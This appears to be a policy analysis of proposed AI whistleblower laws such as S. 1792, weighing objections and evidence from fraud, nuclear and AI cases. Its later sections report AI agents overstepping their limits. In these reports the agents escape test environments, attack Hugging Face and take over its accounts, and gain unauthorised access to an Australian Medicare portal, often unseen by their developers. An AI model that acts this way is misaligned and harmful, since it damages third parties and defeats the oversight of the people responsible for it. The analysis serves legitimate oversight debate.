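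The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments from companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the president in mid-September as opposed to AI regulation. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

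The accord could help whistleblowers somewhat by giving them two more places to report concerns, an external auditor and a committee of directors, both more independent than their managers. If the president's overseer took an interest, a company might hesitate to punish an employee who had spoken to the auditor. But if it fired her anyway, the accord would not give her a claim to reinstatement or back pay. S. 1792 might not help her either, because it does not include private auditors among those who can receive protected reports.

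House Speaker Mike Johnson makes the broader argument for self-regulation. In September he said that AI laboratories do not need the government to tell them to slow down, and that a moratorium on development would end the United States' lead over China (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Johnson was talking about the pace of AI development and did not mention whistleblowers. Someone who agrees with him could consistently support S. 1792, which would not slow any company down. Self-regulation depends on companies keeping their promises, and employees are often the first to know when a company breaks them.

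### Employees who already speak in public

A sceptic could reasonably ask why AI company insiders need a federal statute when they can already attract so much attention. In July 2026 insiders set out their concerns in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His resignation and company leaders' calls for a slower pace put pressure on lawmakers to respond.

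They were mostly free to say these things because a general opinion reveals no secrets. Coxon could tell the public that he feared for humanity without describing any test results. An official who read his thread would learn that an informed person was alarmed, but not which model to examine or what was wrong with it. A researcher who knew that her company had hidden a failed safety test would have to disclose confidential facts for her warning to be useful, and that is when a secrecy agreement or the threat of dismissal matters most.

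Speaking out may also have been easier for those who did than it would be for others. Someone who resigns no longer has a job to lose, though they may give up a lot of money. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. An engineer on a temporary visa, or with a family to support, might be unable to take that risk.

Public dissent is weak evidence on whether Congress should pass S. 1792, because the bill would not have protected it. The bill does not cover social media posts or open letters, and a judge would probably find a prediction of human extinction within a decade too general to count as a specific danger. The events of 2026 are stronger evidence that employees can now criticise AI companies more freely than OpenAI's old exit agreements would have allowed, though that freedom still depends largely on what each company puts in its contracts.

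### Disputes over technical disagreement

The trade groups object that the danger standard is too subjective. For example, a team might find that a new model refuses dangerous questions about biology in 97 of 100 tests. One researcher thinks the three failures make a release irresponsible. Her manager approves the release because he believes other safeguards will catch the dangerous answers. Both are competent, and neither has broken a law.

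Under S. 1792, the researcher could write to a senator that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. If she missed a promotion six months later, she could argue under the "contributing factor" test that her letter was partly to blame. Disagreements over how to respond to a danger are common at AI laboratories, so managers might treat each one as a possible lawsuit. They might avoid candid written criticism of an employee's work, or keep an underperforming researcher because she had once filed a report.

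This is a real drawback, but under the bill a judge would decide whether the researcher's belief was reasonable and whether the company had punished her for reporting it. The judge would not have to decide whether 97 per cent was good enough. The company could release the model over her objection and tell her she was wrong, provided it did not punish her for the report. Fisher Phillips itself advises that one of the best defences is a personnel process that shows a decision was fair, consistent and justified, and a large developer can afford one.

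The firm also tells employers that the bill would not protect bad-faith or intentionally false reports, which is only partly right. The U.S. Senate text has no clause on bad faith. A worker who lied would fail the "reasonably believes" test, but the bill separately protects information about an actual violation, whatever the worker's motive. An engineer who reported a real breach to spite her manager would keep her protection. That is probably the right result, since her motive doesn't make the breach any less serious.

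The trade groups' prediction can be tested in New York, which has a similar standard. If that standard turns ordinary professional disagreements into lawsuits, the state's court records since 2022 should include such cases. That evidence would make the trade groups' argument much more persuasive.

A legislator who still found the standard too vague could narrow it. Protecting only reports of legal violations would remove most of the bill's value, and SB 53's threshold for casualties and damage would exclude many serious dangers. It might be better to protect anyone who reports that a company has broken its own written safety procedures. Luskin proposes this as an addition to the bill, but it would also address the complaint about subjectivity, because a court could compare the company's conduct with its written procedures. As the only standard, it would leave out dangers the company never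 anticipated and reward companies that promise very little.

### Trade secrets and model security

AI companies have better reason than most employers to worry about where their information goes. A report about weak security may reveal how to steal a model, and one about a failed safeguard may reveal how to defeat it. S. 1792 would protect an engineer who sent such a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress or, on one reading, to a local police department. The bill does not require recipients to keep the information confidential or store it securely, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a congressional office than into the company.

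Congress worries about its own security too. The Senate's sergeant at arms has authorised only basic AI chat tools for staff, and NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) quotes Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who says tools that can send data elsewhere are a significant risk for both chambers. He adds that shared documents and email carry a similar risk. An engineer who blows the whistle to Congress would probably do so by email.

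S. 1792 limits the security risk because it protects only lawful acts and does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. The security objection therefore applies much more to the public disclosure amendment that AIWI (2026) recommends than to the bill as Grassley wrote it.

Congress could reduce the remaining risk without giving up the protection. It could let a worker describe the problem to any member but send technical details only to designated people with secure systems. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set a precedent by letting intelligence employees take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general and the two intelligence committees. The main disadvantage is that a short list of recipients is easier to ignore or control. If the only permitted office belonged to an administration that opposed AI regulation, an employee might doubt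 that it would act on a warning. Any such list should therefore include at least one bipartisan congressional committee.

### Costs for small employers

Fisher Phillips noted that S. 1792 could reach every employer that uses AI tools. For example, a dental practice that uses AI software to read X-rays could face the same kind of whistleblower claim as OpenAI.

The money would matter far more to a small employer, such as a dental practice, than to a large one. Suppose a company with twelve employees dismisses a technician who earns $80,000 a year after she reports that its diagnostic software is missing tumours. If she wins after a year without work, the company would owe her twice her lost pay, or $160,000, plus interest and her legal fees. It would also have to pay its own lawyers, even if it won. The aviation procedure that the bill borrows lets the Labor Department award an employer up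 to $1,000 in legal fees, but only if the complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith. A small company might settle a weak claim because defending it would cost more.

Small employers would also have to prepare for complaints they may never receive. Fisher Phillips recommends that companies keep internal messages about AI concerns, train managers to handle reports neutrally and revise their confidentiality agreements. A large developer already has lawyers for this work, but a small business owner may have to do it herself.

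This is probably the best argument for changing the bill, because its sponsors have justified it almost entirely by talking about AI companies. Other federal laws differ on small employers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main ban on discrimination at work, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, while the retaliation ban in the federal workplace safety law has no such minimum. The FRONTIER Act distinguishes between companies by what they do with AI. Businesses that only use tools built by others would have the lightest duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

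A simple exemption for small companies would leave out employees at a twelve-person start-up that develops a dangerous model or has poor security around one. Congress could instead protect reports of legal violations at every employer, but limit protection for reports of dangers that break no law to employees of companies that develop AI or test it for others. The dental technician might then have no federal claim unless she could identify a violation. Alternatively, Congress could keep her protection and reduce the cost of a mistake for very small employers by making them pay single instead of double back pay.

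### Legislating before Congress understands AI

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked an AI "kill switch" bill in September 2026, arguing that Congress should not legislate on the technology before it understands it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had planned to introduce the bill on 16 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A House bill on the same subject would make developers of advanced AI maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. Around the end of the month, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

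Paul has a point about Congress's lack of experience with AI. Senate staff can use three chat tools, but the sergeant at arms has not approved the more capable systems that complete tasks on their own, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that lawmakers are writing rules for technology that many of them have never used. A badly designed kill switch could fail in an emergency, or let an attacker shut down a system that a hospital relies on. The requirement might be difficult to change once companies had built their products around it.

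These arguments concern laws that regulate how companies build or operate AI, which S. 1792 does not do. A senator does not need to know how a kill switch should work to decide that a company may not fire an engineer for telling him it is broken. If Congress understands too little about AI, it has more reason to protect the people who could explain it. Paul's argument against the Kennedy bill can therefore support whistleblower protection, though no public record here shows him making that connection.

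The bill depends on some technical definitions, and many of the judges who would have to apply them know less about AI than a Senate committee does. Sceptics could ask Congress to require an official review of these definitions after a few years. A mistake in a whistleblower law would also be easier to correct than one in a technical standard, because no company would have to redesign a model when Congress amended the law.

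### Federal protection in exchange for preemption

Some whistleblower groups worry about what Congress might demand in return for a federal law. In a coalition letter from Transparency International U.S., the groups strongly support S. 1792 but oppose trading it for broad preemption of state AI laws. They argue that preemption would give whistleblowers less reason to trust that anyone would act on their reports, since the conduct they reported would no longer violate an enforceable law.

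S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so this objection applies to a possible bargain, not to the bill. It could become important if Congress combined the bill with something like the FRONTIER Act. An engineer in Texas might gain from that combination, because she would get a federal right to report and large developers would have federal safety duties. An engineer in California might gain less, since she already has some protection and could lose the state rules that make her reports useful. The coalition would accept a delay in federal protection to keep those state rules, and much of the harm from that delay would fall on the engineer in Texas.

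## Whether insiders reveal dangers that other oversight misses

A federal law for AI whistleblowers would be most valuable if employees could reveal dangers that nobody else would find in time. Supporters tend to take for granted that employees can. Evidence from finance, nuclear power and AI gives this view a good deal of support, but in some cases employees missed the danger, and in others they reported it to people who did nothing.

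### The argument from hidden information

A company that trains an AI model also tests it and sees what goes wrong during development. Outsiders can study the model after its release, but they usually cannot see which tests the company skipped or which safeguards failed before launch.

Some risks arise before outsiders have anything to study. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how developers use their own systems, reports that companies already run some models internally, sometimes for a long time before releasing them. It adds that companies may have strong reasons to keep their most advanced systems in-house permanently, for example to automate research on the next model. Someone could still steal a model that the company never sells, and the model could still escape from a test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026.

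Regulators know little about a company's internal AI systems unless the company tells them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. Whether a law applies may depend on a model's computing power, abilities and use, but regulators often cannot demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. A company could therefore run a powerful system illegally for years without detection "absent whistleblower disclosure or eventual external release".

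California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly address this by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that it is still unclear what information developers should provide, and proposes that they cover each internal model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. Even then, officials would depend on the honesty and competence of the people who write the summaries.

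Employees give officials a source of information that the company does not control. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that a user who makes a little effort to get around the safeguards can get extremely effective help making a biological weapon. An official who had read only the company's public statements might never think to ask about the test, but the employee who ran it could explain the problem in five minutes. Luskin adds that authorities rely more heavily on employees when an industry has few rules.

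This reasoning is older than today's AI models. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (UCLA Law Review, 2019) suggested whistleblowing as a response to systems that are hard to understand and that companies protect as trade secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts who advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, gives whistleblowers an important role in revealing both misconduct and industry-wide risks.

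For a warning to prevent a catastrophe, someone inside the company must notice the danger and report it, and the person who receives the report must be able to act in time. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee recognises a serious danger in 60 per cent of cases and reports it outside the company in 30 per cent of those, and that half of those reports reach someone who can stop it. Whistleblowing would then prevent 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9 per cent of the disasters. If legal protection doubled the share of employees who reported, the figure would rise to 18 per cent. But if officials could act on only one warning in ten, it would be 3.6 per cent even with that protection. A ban on retaliation mainly affects whether people report, and does much less to help them recognise a danger or to give officials the power to stop it.

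### Employees, auditors and outside evaluators

Audits and incident reports have advantages over whistleblowing. Employees report only what they happen to see and decide to mention. An auditor can check every safeguard against the same standard, and a reporting deadline requires the company to tell the government about an incident even if no employee is willing to.

Employees are most useful where other oversight depends on the company's cooperation. An auditor reads the documents the company provides, but an employee may know that one is missing. An outside evaluator tests the version of a model the company supplies, but an employee may know that the company plans to release a different one. A company may decide that a strange event was too minor to report, and an employee who saw it can disagree.

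Staff may hold back from an auditor because they fear dismissal. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that they might also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. It also cites research showing that groups can behave dishonestly when everyone shares the reward, which is a particular concern at AI companies, where a successful launch can raise the value of all employees' shares. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, clear instructions about what to tell reviewers, and strong whistleblower protection.

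*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance, points out that even a willing employee needs enough information to recognise a problem. A company that protects its secrets by dividing a project among teams who know little about each other's work may leave no single employee able to see the danger. The study suggests agreeing on the limits of protected reports in advance. Whistleblowers could describe a possible violation and tell investigators where to look, but could transfer models, data or code only through secure technology.

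Whistleblowing cannot replace an authority with the power to act on reports. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), which argues for stronger protections, calls having such an authority "equally important".

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Too few AI cases are public to measure how often employees reveal dangers, but researchers have studied who reveals corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding weak ones, and identified who first revealed each fraud. Employees revealed about 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Most came to light in other ways, including through journalists and industry regulators.

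Financial rewards seemed to make a large difference. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The study shows that retaliation is a real problem, but its strongest evidence about what brings people forward concerns rewards, which S. 1792 does not offer.

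The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, found a larger role for tips. For its 2024 survey, it collected 1,921 cases from investigators around the world who had worked on them. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, while external audits exposed 3 per cent. Employees provided 52 per cent of the tips, so they exposed roughly 22 per cent of the frauds (0.43 × 0.52). But the survey covers fraud against the employer, such as a bookkeeper stealing from the accounts. A company usually wants to hear about that, whereas a report about a dangerous model could delay its most important product.

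Whistleblowers may also help regulators act faster. In a 2018 study, Andrew Call and three colleagues compared employees' complaints to the US government with enforcement actions over false financial reporting. They found that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner and penalties were higher. This may be partly because employees are more likely to report the clearest cases.

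Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblowers' tips led to about 70 per cent of the civil fraud money the Justice Department recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The figure also does not show how much the government would have recovered without those tips.

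*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the agency awarded only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep decline that may reflect closer scrutiny of claims. Future whistleblowers may be less willing to take risks if they see fewer payments.

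For their own study, which was not limited to finance, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, a range that allows for missing information, and fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40 per cent of the whistleblowers. Half first reported the problem internally, but by their last report more than 80 per cent had gone outside the organisation.

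The high share of employees does not show that employees reveal most wrongdoing, because Beri and Baker selected only people who had blown the whistle successfully. Their sample also favours famous cases, and only a fifth involved safety violations. One of their findings suggests that whistleblowing may come too late to prevent an AI disaster. Most whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but where Beri and Baker could establish how long continuing wrongdoing lasted, the median was three years. AI companies often release several new models in three years.

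Fraud is an imperfect guide to catastrophic risk for other reasons. Fraud is illegal, so an employee who finds two sets of accounts knows something is wrong, and an investigator can check the accounts. An employee who thinks a model might help someone cause an epidemic is predicting an event that may never happen. Investigators can also recover stolen money after a fraud is discovered, but a warning about a catastrophe is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe happens.

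Fraud studies also leave out the frauds that nobody discovered. In later work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Nobody has a similar estimate for hidden dangers at AI companies.

### Millstone and Davis-Besse

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because its employees warn about rare accidents with terrible consequences. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that workers at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut were moving all its fuel into a storage pool at each refuelling. The plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. They were also supposed to wait 250 hours after shutting down the reactor, but sometimes started after only 65, which shortened the outage and saved money. Galatis feared the pool's cooling system could not safely handle so much hot fuel.

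Galatis spent more than three years trying to get the company to fix the problem, then petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in August 1995. Millstone 1 shut down for refuelling that November and never restarted. After *Time* put him on its cover in March 1996, regulators found much wider safety problems at the site, and its other two reactors stayed closed for more than two years. The Commission fined the company $2.1 million and ordered it to have an independent organisation oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns.

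The Commission's inspector general found that staff had already known about the refuelling practice for years and had failed to deal with it. Galatis still made a difference, because he made the practice impossible to ignore and the Commission had the power to keep reactors shut. No accident had happened, so it is impossible to say whether he prevented one.

An inspection, not an insider, revealed one of the nuclear industry's most alarming failures. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel at the top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had pressed the company to carry out the inspection after similar reactors developed cracks. Plant staff had seen acid deposits for years, and the company later admitted that employees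 had misled the Commission about its earlier inspections.

Employees at both plants already had federal whistleblower protection. At Millstone an employee forced a slow regulator to act, while at Davis-Besse the regulator's inspection found what employees had missed or hidden. The nuclear industry benefited from both whistleblowers and inspections, and from a regulator with far more power than any federal agency has over AI developers.

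### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, revealed the most serious AI incident of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test between 11 and 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The companies made official contact around 20 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement.

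If that is right, nobody at OpenAI could have disclosed the attack before Hugging Face did. OpenAI confirmed its role within five days of the announcement, so a whistleblower could have revealed it at most five days sooner. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* also quotes the company as saying it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

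Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time, and the employees said no new safeguards followed. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said that it takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

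This is probably the best evidence from 2026 for protecting AI whistleblowers. The employees noticed a weakness before the attack and told people who could have fixed it. If they had had a clear legal right to report it outside the company, they might have told a senator while there was still time to act.

It is less clear that telling a senator would have prevented the attack. Nothing in the published account shows that the employees predicted a break-in, and no federal agency had clear authority to stop the tests, though the FRONTIER Act would create it. Their warning may also have seemed less decisive at the time than it does in hindsight. Employees at a large laboratory raise many concerns. Reporters look for the ones that came true, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that did not.

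Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI also missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests, and failed to act on them. A whistleblower cannot report a sign that everybody missed, but an employee who saw managers ignore one would have something valuable to tell an outsider.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff often did not know what its agents were doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes two cases. In the first, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and appeared to be looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face's network as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than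 the company had described. In the second, which involved the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, discovered it.

These cases undermine the claim by Sayidali and colleagues that employees see AI's risks first. Agents can take thousands of actions in a test, and people may not read the records until an outsider complains. DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed attacks that their AI systems carried out without the companies' knowledge. Better monitoring would have helped more than whistleblower protection in such cases, though an employee could still warn that nobody was checking the records.

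OpenAI also seems to have been slow to listen to outsiders. Security researchers who found flaws in its systems said the company initially disregarded their reports, though OpenAI says it took immediate action. One group, Hacktron, found a way into OpenAI's systems in July and said the company at first objected to its methods. OpenAI later apologised and paid the researchers $6,500. If these accounts are fair, OpenAI had warnings but needed to hear them from someone it could not easily dismiss. An employee speaking privately to a manager is not in that position.

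### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff knew about the incident weeks before the victim did. An internal agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government released to parliament in November.

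| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security weakness | 88 |
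| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the access for most of the first 54 days. The company discovered it while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack, so an employee could hardly have reported it much earlier. People at OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before the Australian government found out. An employee who told Australia as soon as the security team recorded the incident could have cut the 83-day delay by about a third.

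OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agency a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). A company may have good reason to check the facts before alarming a government, but it can tell the victim about a security weakness while still investigating. Nothing published so far shows that any employee objected to the delay or considered reporting the incident independently.

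Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. An employee who used the same inbox could have faced the same wait. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach.

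Services Australia runs benefit programmes for a foreign government, so it probably does not count as one of the recipients to whom S. 1792 would protect disclosures. An employee who wanted legal protection would have been safer telling a senator or the FBI, but Australia would then have depended on them to pass the information on quickly.

### Posts before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In another case, OpenAI's staff had information about a dangerous user that police lacked. In June 2025 the company's automated system flagged disturbing posts about gun violence that a person in Canada had written to ChatGPT, and about a dozen staff reviewed them. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 that person became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27,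 according to Van Dort, writing for the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology. OpenAI contacted the authorities after the shooting.

An auditor or a test of the model would probably not have found those posts in time, but an employee who disagreed with the company's decision could have called the police. No one knows whether that would have prevented the shooting. S. 1792 might not have protected the employee for calling, because the employee would have had to argue that the danger came from AI and not only from the person using it.

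Encouraging employees to send private conversations to the police on their own judgement also has risks. Many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and some might stop asking it for help if they thought the company's staff would report them. A clear company rule on when to call the police would probably work better, especially if employees could safely report managers who broke it.

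## Whether the drafted protections would work

An employee who knows about a danger still has to decide whether it is safe to report it. An invented case shows how far each law would protect such an employee. An engineer tests models for dangerous abilities at a privately held frontier developer in San Francisco. She finds a weakness in the isolated environment where the company runs its tests, and reasonably believes that the next model could use it to escape. Testing the model there would break no law. Her manager disagrees and decides to go ahead. She repeats her warning, and the company fires her.

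The table shows whether each law would make that firing unlawful, depending on who received the second warning and on her working arrangement.

| Who warns whom | Existing federal law | SB 53 | S. 1792 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tells her manager | No | Only if she expects catastrophic harm | Probably | No |
| Employee tells a regulator or law enforcement agency | No | Only if she expects catastrophic harm | Probably | No |
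| Employee tells a member of Congress | No | Doubtful | Probably | No |
| Employee tells a journalist | No | No | No | No |
| Independent contractor tells an agency | No | No | Probably | No |
| Employee of an outside evaluation firm tells an agency | No | No | Probably against her own firm, doubtful against the developer | No |
| Unpaid outside researcher tells an agency | No | No | No | No |

Existing federal law doesn't protect an employee who sees a danger but has no violation to report, though a government contract could change that. The statute for employees of federal contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger made to members of Congress or company officials who investigate misconduct, among others. If her employer sold models to a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy, she could at least argue that the statute covers her.

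SB 53 probably covers her because her job is to assess the risk of such incidents. It might not cover a colleague who trains models and noticed the same weakness. She would also need reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so she would have to explain what the model could do after it escaped. S. 1792 has no job requirement or casualty threshold. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill for these reasons and argues that it still protects employers' legitimate interests.

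The manager's decision to overrule her strengthens her position under S. 1792, because she can now say that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Her position in New York would also be stronger, because she has already raised the problem internally, as section 740 usually requires employees to do first.

She would lose protection under all four laws if she spoke to a journalist. She might also lose it by refusing to run the test. S. 1792 protects people who provide information or take part in investigations, but it does not mention refusal. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposed amendments to S. 1792, would protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. That would not help this engineer, because the test is lawful. She would need a right closer to a truck driver's right to refuse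 to drive an unsafe vehicle.

The FRONTIER Act would not make her firing unlawful, but it could give her a violation to report. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Her company might break the general federal law against false statements if it knowingly told the government that the test environment was secure when it was not. She could then report that violation under California's section 1102.5.

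The bill also gives some outside evaluators a way to warn the government. A licensed verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But this duty falls on the organisation, and an evaluator whose boss rejected her finding would have no personal protection if she reported it anyway.

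### Proving that the company responded badly

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from S. 1792, so that the bill would protect an employee who reports a danger whether or not the company responded appropriately. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and that an employer could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. In the engineer's case, the company might add one more alarm to the test environment and say it had dealt with her concern.

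The description of a double burden of proof overstates the difficulty. The engineer would have to prove only that she reasonably believed the response was inadequate, not that it actually was. Still, the deletion would remove any doubt about whether her first warning counts.

The main objection is that, without the condition, many routine reports by an evaluation team could become protected disclosures, and almost anyone the company later dismissed from that team could claim retaliation. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in the federal civil service. When employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing make a disclosure in the normal course of their duties, they must also show that the agency acted in reprisal for it. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce weak claims, but it would also make claims harder to win for the employees most likely to discover something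 serious.

### Complaints to the Labor Department

S. 1792 would send every retaliation complaint to the Labor Department first, and the department's record under Sarbanes-Oxley is discouraging. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined the first three years of cases and reported in 2007 that 3.6 per cent of whistleblowers won at the initial investigation and 6.5 per cent won on appeal within the department. In 2008 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing department records, reported that the department had ruled for whistleblowers in 17 of 1,273 complaints (1.3 per cent) and dismissed 841.

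Workers fare somewhat better when settlements are counted. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined complaints under all the laws that OSHA then enforced. It found that about a fifth of those closed in the 2007 fiscal year ended in the worker's favour, mostly through settlements. Settlement terms are often private, so this figure does not show whether a typical worker received a year's pay or a few weeks' pay.

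Workers' success rate could be low even if the department treats them fairly. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer, so the department receives many weak complaints, and employers have good reason to settle the strong ones. But some early complaints failed for reasons that had little to do with their merits. Gitau and colleagues cite an objection by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that loophole in 2010.

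S. 1792 would avoid the subsidiary problem because it defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. But it would bring back the 90-day filing deadline that Sarbanes-Oxley originally set. Many of the complaints in Moberly's study failed on legal grounds such as missing that deadline, and Congress doubled it to 180 days in the same 2010 law. The deadline may be the easiest serious flaw in the bill to fix, since the change would take only one sentence.

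Delay is harder to fix. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that OSHA took about nine months on average to close a whistleblower investigation. If that is still typical, many AI workers would reach the 180-day mark without a decision and could go to federal court. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls this option critical because it spares workers long administrative delays and lets them go before a jury. The option has good precedent, including in the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations and which the National Law Review recommends as a model. But a court case can add years, and the worker has to find a lawyer willing to take it.

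A preliminary order to reinstate a worker helps only if it is enforced, and federal judges have disagreed about whether courts may enforce the department's orders. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose injunctions like those available in California, and cite the federal mine safety law as another precedent. A laboratory could reasonably object to restoring a worker's access to its most sensitive models while fighting her in court. Paying her salary during the case instead would avoid that problem, but it would also keep her away from the work where she noticed the danger.

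### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

Even with a fast and generous procedure, a worker must connect her firing to her report. The case of the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026 shows why this is difficult. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had opposed a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

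No public finding shows which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as an example of retaliation that almost nobody can prove. But the short interval between her objection and her firing fits both accounts, since a colleague may complain about an executive in the same month that the executive opposes a launch. A judge deciding between them would want evidence, nearly all of it held by OpenAI, of when the colleague first complained, whether the people who decided to fire her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of similar conduct.

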